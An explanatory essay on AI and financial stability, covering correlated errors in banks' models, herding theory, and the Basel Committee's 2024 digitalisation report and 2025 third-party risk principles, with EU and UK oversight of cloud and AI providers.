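In a hypothetical example, ten banks of equal size use models to estimate the value of the homes that secure their loans. Each model's error has an average of zero and a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of σ = 10%. If some banks overestimate while others underestimate, their errors partly cancel out across the system. How much they cancel depends on ρ, the correlation between any two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

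To find the typical size of the average error for n banks, start with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n separate variances, nσ², plus a term ρσ² for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of banks. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n). Its square root is the standard deviation:

σ√(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. Adding more banks therefore helps cancel out the independent part of their errors, but not the shared part.

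| Correlation (ρ) | Typical average error, 10 banks | Typical average error, 100 banks | Number of independent models as good as the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, ten banks are barely more accurate than one bank with one model. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the ten banks overvalue homes by more than 10% on average rises from about 1 in 1,300 with independent models to about 1 in 7. Even a low correlation makes the average error much larger. An increase from 0 to 0.2 adds more to the error than an increase from 0.5 to 0.8.

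Banks would presumably adopt similar AI models because those models are better, and the improvement might make up for the correlated errors, depending on how correlated the errors of their old models were. If the old errors were independent, new models with a correlation of 0.8 would have to cut each bank's typical error from 10% to about 3.5% to leave the system as safe as before. But the old errors were probably correlated, since banks already used similar data and methods. If their correlation was 0.5, cutting each bank's typical error to about 8.2% would be enough, which seems much easier.

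So the argument that AI makes the system more fragile depends on the change in correlation and the improvement in accuracy, and Hernández de Cos gave no estimate of either. The formula also treats correlation as constant. Models might give different predictions for ordinary borrowers and still all rely on the assumption that house prices won't fall nationwide. Their errors would look almost unrelated in normal years and move together in a crash, so a correlation measured in normal years could badly understate the correlation in a crash.

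### What theory and experiments can show

Herding can happen even when every bank is calm and rational. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each bank has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The first two banks each receive a clue that the company is unsound and cut its credit. A third bank's clue suggests the company is sound, but it can see what the other two did. Together, the three clues leave a 70% chance that the company is unsound, so the third bank also cuts its credit, as does every bank after it. Yet if the company is in fact sound, there is a 9% chance that the first two clues are both wrong and every bank cuts its credit by mistake.

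An AI system that acted only on its own clue would interrupt the chain of copying, though its own choices would be somewhat less accurate. This is the best reason to think that AI could reduce herding. Economists can test it in a laboratory by using language models in place of people, giving each model a private clue and showing it what earlier participants chose. If the models copied earlier choices less than people do, this would be evidence against the fear that AI will spread panic.

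The experiment would not be evidence about correlated models, though, because the experimenter hands out independent clues. Ten copies of one language model could each follow their own clue, and the experimenter would see no herding. At real banks, the ten copies might work from much the same data and reach the same wrong conclusion without any of them following another. AI could easily reduce herding and increase correlated errors at the same time.

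Another strand of theory covers decisions that are worthwhile only if enough others make the same one. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial stability and AI, cites the best-known model of this kind, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's 1998 account of self-fulfilling currency attacks. Speculators profit from selling a currency with a fixed exchange rate only if enough of them sell to force the government to abandon the rate. If they all know exactly how strong the economy is, and know that the others know it too, there is a middle range of economic strength in which an attack succeeds if they expect one and never starts if they don't. Morris and Shin showed that if speculators' estimates instead differ slightly, an attack happens if, and only if, the economy is weaker than a particular threshold.

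Small differences of opinion can therefore make a crisis easier to predict. If firms relied on the same AI model, and knew that their rivals did, their opinions would differ less. They might then all stay calm or all rush to pull out, and economic conditions would do little to explain which. Morris and Shin did not consider this case, so extending the theory to it shows only that the mechanism is possible.

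The speed of AI trading could make a large sell-off worse. A trading system that treats a fall in prices as minor may buy, which steadies the market. If it calculates that the firm using it may not survive, it may sell at once, because the first sellers get the best prices. If many firms use such systems, markets could become calmer after small shocks but more volatile after large ones, so a long quiet period would be poor evidence that AI had made them safer.

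Experiments can show which feature causes a run, because a researcher can repeat the same simulated crisis thousands of times and change one feature at a time, such as whether the participants can see one another's choices. But the researcher decides what the participants know and what they stand to gain. Real firms have staff who can overrule a model, and a central bank may step in with loans. An experiment can therefore make a mechanism more or less believable, but a supervisor can't use it to estimate how likely a run is or how large it would be.

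ECB Banking Supervision held workshops with banks that use AI for credit risk and fraud detection, and many of them considered themselves well equipped to manage the risks. They may be right about their own models, but their confidence has little bearing on the macroprudential risk because no bank can see whether its rivals' models make the same mistakes.

Supervisors are in a better position to check for shared errors, although their usual work may make banks' models more alike. In Geneva, Hernández de Cos defended the Basel rules' use of several measures of a bank's strength, arguing that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. The same reasoning favours variety among banks' models, which a supervisor will reduce by asking every bank to adopt the most accurate method. To look for shared errors, supervisors could give all banks the same invented borrowers and the same severe recession,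 then compare the losses their models predict. Near-identical predictions would be a warning sign, though they could also mean that the models are all correct.

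## The Basel Committee's digitalisation report and third-party risk principles

Hernández de Cos gave his speeches in a personal capacity, but the Basel Committee was also working on the same risks. Its 2018 paper on fintech, which set out the five scenarios he used in Frankfurt, came out a year before he became chair. In March 2021, when he was chair, the Committee issued principles for operational resilience, under which banks should assume that disruptions will occur and prepare to keep critical services running. It published two newsletters in March 2022, one on AI and machine learning and one on third and fourth parties.

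### The May 2024 report

The Basel Committee's *Digitalisation of finance* (2024) took stock of what had changed since the fintech paper. It appeared on 16 May 2024, according to the Basel Committee (2024), less than four weeks before Hernández de Cos left the chair. It draws on a survey of supervisors and talks with outside experts, and it ends with eight implications, which in short are:

1. Banks should limit, and supervisors should monitor, the risks of digitalisation and their effect on traditional financial risks.
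2. Supervisors should leave room for responsible innovation while keeping banks safe.
3. Firms outside banking now sell services that only banks used to offer, so the same activity with the same risk should face the same rules.
4. Data are a critical resource and need safeguards to match.
5. Banks should manage the risks of using service providers, and supervisors should look for providers on which many banks depend.
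6. Human judgement should keep its place in risk management and supervision.
7. Banks and supervisors need staff who understand the technology.
8. Bank supervisors should work with other authorities, at home and abroad.

The Committee said that these were not formal standards. It warned that big tech companies could become dominant in financial services because of their data and existing user networks. It also acknowledged that the spread of banking services to other firms challenges a system built on supervising banks as entities. But it responded with the familiar principle of equal rules for equal activities, and did not propose rules for whole big tech groups.

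The Committee was fairly positive about cloud computing. It accepted that a cloud provider can often run systems at least as robust as a bank's own, provided the bank chooses the right security and backup options. The provider protects the infrastructure, but the bank is responsible for securing what it puts there, including its encryption keys, so its data can leak even when the provider's systems are working properly.

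Some banks accepted their dependence on a cloud provider because a single platform is cheaper and easier to run, while others spread their work across several clouds or kept part of it on their own machines. Minna Bank, a Japanese digital bank that runs entirely on public clouds, uses Google for its core banking systems, Amazon for its contact centre and Microsoft for its employees' desktops. It chose this arrangement to combine the best features of each. That is a sensible reason, but the arrangement adds little resilience, because Amazon's contact centre cannot take over customers' accounts if Google's service stops. To be resilient to such an outage, a bank has to be able to run the same service on two clouds.

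In early 2024, the Committee found that banks were using AI cautiously, and generative AI mostly in internal pilots. The technology has changed a great deal since. The Committee's account of Italian lenders is less dated. They used machine learning to score loan applicants, and a credit analyst made the final decision. Some already planned to drop the analyst from quick loans after a test period, and only half had developed standards to prevent discrimination. Banks will have a constant financial reason to ignore the sixth implication, because much of the saving from automation comes from removing the person.

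The system-wide risks the Committee lists are close to those Hernández de Cos had been describing. They include faster contagion, automated models that amplify price swings, and reliance on a few cloud providers and foundation models. The Committee added that one company may supply both a bank's AI model and its cloud. It also conceded that many of the safeguards banks use have not been through a downturn. He had said much the same about AI a month earlier in Washington. He chaired the Committee while it prepared the report, so this agreement is not independent support for his views. But because the Committee works by consensus, it does show that others shared them.

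### Who was responsible for the third-party principles

The Basel Committee then issued more detailed guidance on service providers under Hernández de Cos's successor, Erik Thedéen. On 9 July 2024, four weeks after Thedéen took over, it opened a consultation on twelve principles for managing third-party risk (Basel Committee 2024). It published the final text on 10 December 2025, with Thedéen still chair (Basel Committee 2025). By then Hernández de Cos was running the BIS, which does not decide the Committee's standards, so it would be wrong to attribute the principles to him.

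Still, part of the groundwork dates from his time. Two of the main requirements in the Basel Committee's draft *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2024) refer to the core principles that the Committee revised in April 2024. One is that a bank should have a board-approved framework for third-party risk, and the other is that supervisors should be able to obtain information from banks about their suppliers. Four weeks is a short time to write such a document, so much of the drafting probably took place while he was chair. It is unclear how much of it the members had settled before he left.

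### The twelve principles

The Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) replaces, for banks, the 2005 paper *Outsourcing in financial services* by the Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance regulators. Outsourcing usually means paying another firm to do something the bank could do itself, such as payroll. Banks now also buy services they never provided for themselves, and the 2025 principles cover these services as well as outsourcing.

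| Principle | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank's board | Oversee third-party risk, approve a strategy and decide how much disruption the bank can tolerate |
| 2 | The bank's board | Ensure that senior managers carry out the strategy and report back |
| 3 | The bank | Assess the risks before and throughout an arrangement |
| 4 | The bank | Investigate a provider before signing |
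| 5 | The bank | Put rights and duties in a binding written contract |
| 6 | The bank | Commit enough resources to bringing in a new provider |
| 7 | The bank | Monitor performance, risks and importance, and respond to problems |
| 8 | The bank | Maintain plans to keep operating if the service fails |
| 9 | The bank | Prepare for both planned and unplanned exits |
| 10 | Supervisors | Examine third-party risk as part of their regular assessment of banks |
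| 11 | Supervisors | Look for risks to the whole system, including from concentration |
| 12 | Supervisors | Coordinate across sectors and borders |

The strictest expectations apply to critical services, meaning those whose failure could significantly impair the bank's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. A bank can therefore be less strict about its word-processing software than about its payment system. The Committee said when it opened the consultation that the principles apply to AI, although they do not mention it because the Committee wanted them to outlast any particular technology.

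### How one bank would apply them

Suppose a large bank wants to buy an AI service that checks every outgoing payment for fraud. The seller is a small software company that uses another developer's foundation model, which runs on a big cloud provider's machines. This invented example follows the stages in the final principles.

**Risk assessment.** The bank classes the service as critical because, if the checks stopped, it would have to delay payments or send them unchecked. It decides that it can tolerate an interruption of two hours. It also finds that its mobile app runs on the same cloud, so one failure could stop both.

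**Due diligence.** The bank then examines the seller's finances, staff, security and record, and asks which suppliers the seller could not do without. It checks whether the seller could recover within two hours and whether anyone else offers a similar service. The bank should also consider the risk of not buying, since its old fraud system may be missing more cases every year.

**Contract.** The contract gives the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the seller. It states where the data will be, who owns them, how quickly the seller must restore the service and how much recent data it may lose. An important clause requires the seller to tell the bank about incidents and material changes, and to pass on the relevant obligations to the AI developer and the cloud provider, which the Committee calls "key nth parties" because the service cannot run without them. A new version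 of the foundation model could well be a material change, but the seller can only give notice if the developer has told it first.

**Monitoring.** The bank enters all three companies in a register and maps how its services depend on them. It reviews the arrangement regularly and shouldn't rely on a security certificate alone. The principles call for performance indicators but leave the bank to choose the right ones. For an AI fraud model, the bank needs to track accuracy as well as outages, because the model can be available all month while missing more and more fraud.

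**Continuity and exit.** For a short outage, the bank might fall back on simple rules, such as holding payments above a certain amount to new recipients. It needs a separate plan for leaving the seller, whether at the end of the contract or suddenly, for example if the seller goes bankrupt. That plan covers the transfer of data, software and models, the staff involved and the cost. The bank can take its payment records with it, but perhaps not the model, and it would have to test a replacement before relying on it. If the new seller uses the same cloud, the bank will still depend on the same cloud provider.

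### What changed after the consultation

The banking industry supported common principles but objected that the draft went too far. The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2024), a trade association with about 400 members, argued that the draft defined "critical" too broadly, so that a late tax form, for instance, could count as a failure to meet a legal obligation. GFMA's *Consultation response* (2024), from a group of three financial trade associations, made the same point. It added that under the draft's wording, almost any firm in a supply chain could be said to "support" a critical service.

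In its December 2025 announcement, the Committee said only that the final text built on the outcome of the consultation. It did not answer the comments individually, so readers can only infer its response from the changes to the text.

| Subject | Draft, July 2024 | Final text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties that can make a service critical | All legal and regulatory compliance obligations | "Key" obligations only |
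| Key nth party | Supports a critical service, or can access confidential bank data | Supports a critical service and is essential to it |
| Joint testing of continuity plans | Banks should consider it with providers in general | Banks should consider it for critical arrangements |
| Incident reporting in contracts for critical services | Banks should consider requiring it | Banks should require it |
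| Several minor services that could fail together | No special treatment | Banks should treat them like critical ones if a joint failure could severely affect the bank |
| Monitoring concentration across the sector | Supervisors are "best placed" to do it | Supervisors "have a role to play" |

The industry won most of the arguments about scope. The Committee also dropped a clause that would have required critical providers to insure themselves, and a remark that smaller banks, which may rely even more on outside providers, could also benefit from the principles. Most of the narrowing seems reasonable, since a bank that treats everything as critical has less time for the services that are. But the definition of "key nth party" now excludes a subcontractor that can read customers' data but isn't essential to the service, so a bank need not list it in the register, even though a leak there could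 do great harm.

The new treatment of minor services made the text stricter. It matters for AI, because several minor tools can share one foundation model.

The Committee also kept its call for rights to audit key nth parties directly, at least for critical arrangements, in the final text. The IIF had argued that a bank has no contract with its supplier's suppliers and is unlikely to obtain direct rights over them, and had proposed that banks get the information through the supplier instead. Banks can share an audit or use an independent auditor, which makes direct audits more practical. But a mid-sized bank is unlikely to get one of the largest cloud companies to accept its terms, and the Committee did not give the specific advice the IIF had requested on what to do when a provider refuses to change its standard contract.

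Both associations also warned about the registers. A supervisor that collects them from every bank has a record of the sector's weak points, which would be very useful to an attacker. The associations wanted supervisors to collect less information and protect it better. This is a good objection, and the final principles set no security standard for the supervisors' own copies.

Technology companies also took part, since banks will ask them for these terms. Microsoft (2024) supported the aim of a common baseline with room for flexibility.

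### What banks cannot do alone

The principles are meant for large international banks and their supervisors and, like the Committee's other guidance, do not bind banks directly. They place no duties on cloud companies or AI developers, and affect them only through contracts. They also do not include the shared data vault or the circuit-breaker that Hernández de Cos had discussed in Bilbao.

A bank can reduce its own dependence on a provider, but this barely changes concentration across the sector. Suppose, for example, that provider A runs 60% of banks' critical systems and provider B runs 40%, with spare capacity for another 10%. Every customer of A has an exit plan to move to B. Each bank can test its plan successfully, because a test moves only one bank. But if A fails for good, 60% of the sector's systems will need a new provider and B will have room for only 10%, so the plans cannot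 all work at once.

Even with enough space, moving takes time. The IIF pointed out that leaving a provider during a crisis can make both the crisis and the move harder to manage, and it wanted more weight on continuity plans. That seems right for outages, which usually end long before a bank could complete a move. Exit plans are more useful when a provider is slowly failing, raising its prices or leaving a country. The final text says that where a critical service has no alternative provider, the bank's continuity plan should set out how to keep the service going. It doesn't explain how a bank could do this, and for some services there may be no good way.

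Only someone with access to every bank's register could spot the shortage of space at provider B. Principle 11 gives supervisors that task, and the final text adds that they could then consider measures "within their powers". But in May 2024 the Committee reported that most supervisors had no direct powers over providers. Those supervisors could tell banks to manage the risk better but couldn't order a cloud company to build more backup capacity. GFMA, which speaks for financial firms, said enforcing rules only against banks could be ineffective when the provider serves the whole industry.

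### Direct oversight in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK have both created such powers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2024) observed that the two regimes have similar objectives but different approaches.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It lets the European Supervisory Authorities designate technology providers as critical to finance. One of the authorities then leads the oversight of each provider and can demand documents, carry out inspections, recommend changes and ask for reports on what the provider has done about them. In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although banks can use some of their models through cloud companies on the list.

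The main weakness is that the overseer can recommend changes but cannot order them. If a provider refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of the service. This threat is believable when banks can replace the service, but a provider whose cloud runs much of the sector knows that a suspension would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate critical third parties. The financial regulators can then set rules for the services these companies supply to the sector and give them directions, which are stronger than recommendations. The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to designated companies. A year later the Treasury had still not designated any, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay.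 By then the EU had providers under oversight, although its powers were weaker on paper.

Direct oversight can address some problems that banks cannot. An overseer can ask a cloud company how many banks would lose service if one data centre failed, and whether it has the capacity to move them all at once. It can also examine a supplier that several providers share. But oversight does not create more providers, and it may help the largest ones if banks take designation as a sign of quality. In 2024, GFMA described these regimes as in their infancy, with their practical problems still unknown. The most important providers are American and operate worldwide, so European authorities need cooperation from abroad to see the whole of their systems. Principle 12 encourages this cooperation through information-sharing, joint exercises and joint examinations, but lets each authority decide how much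 to share.
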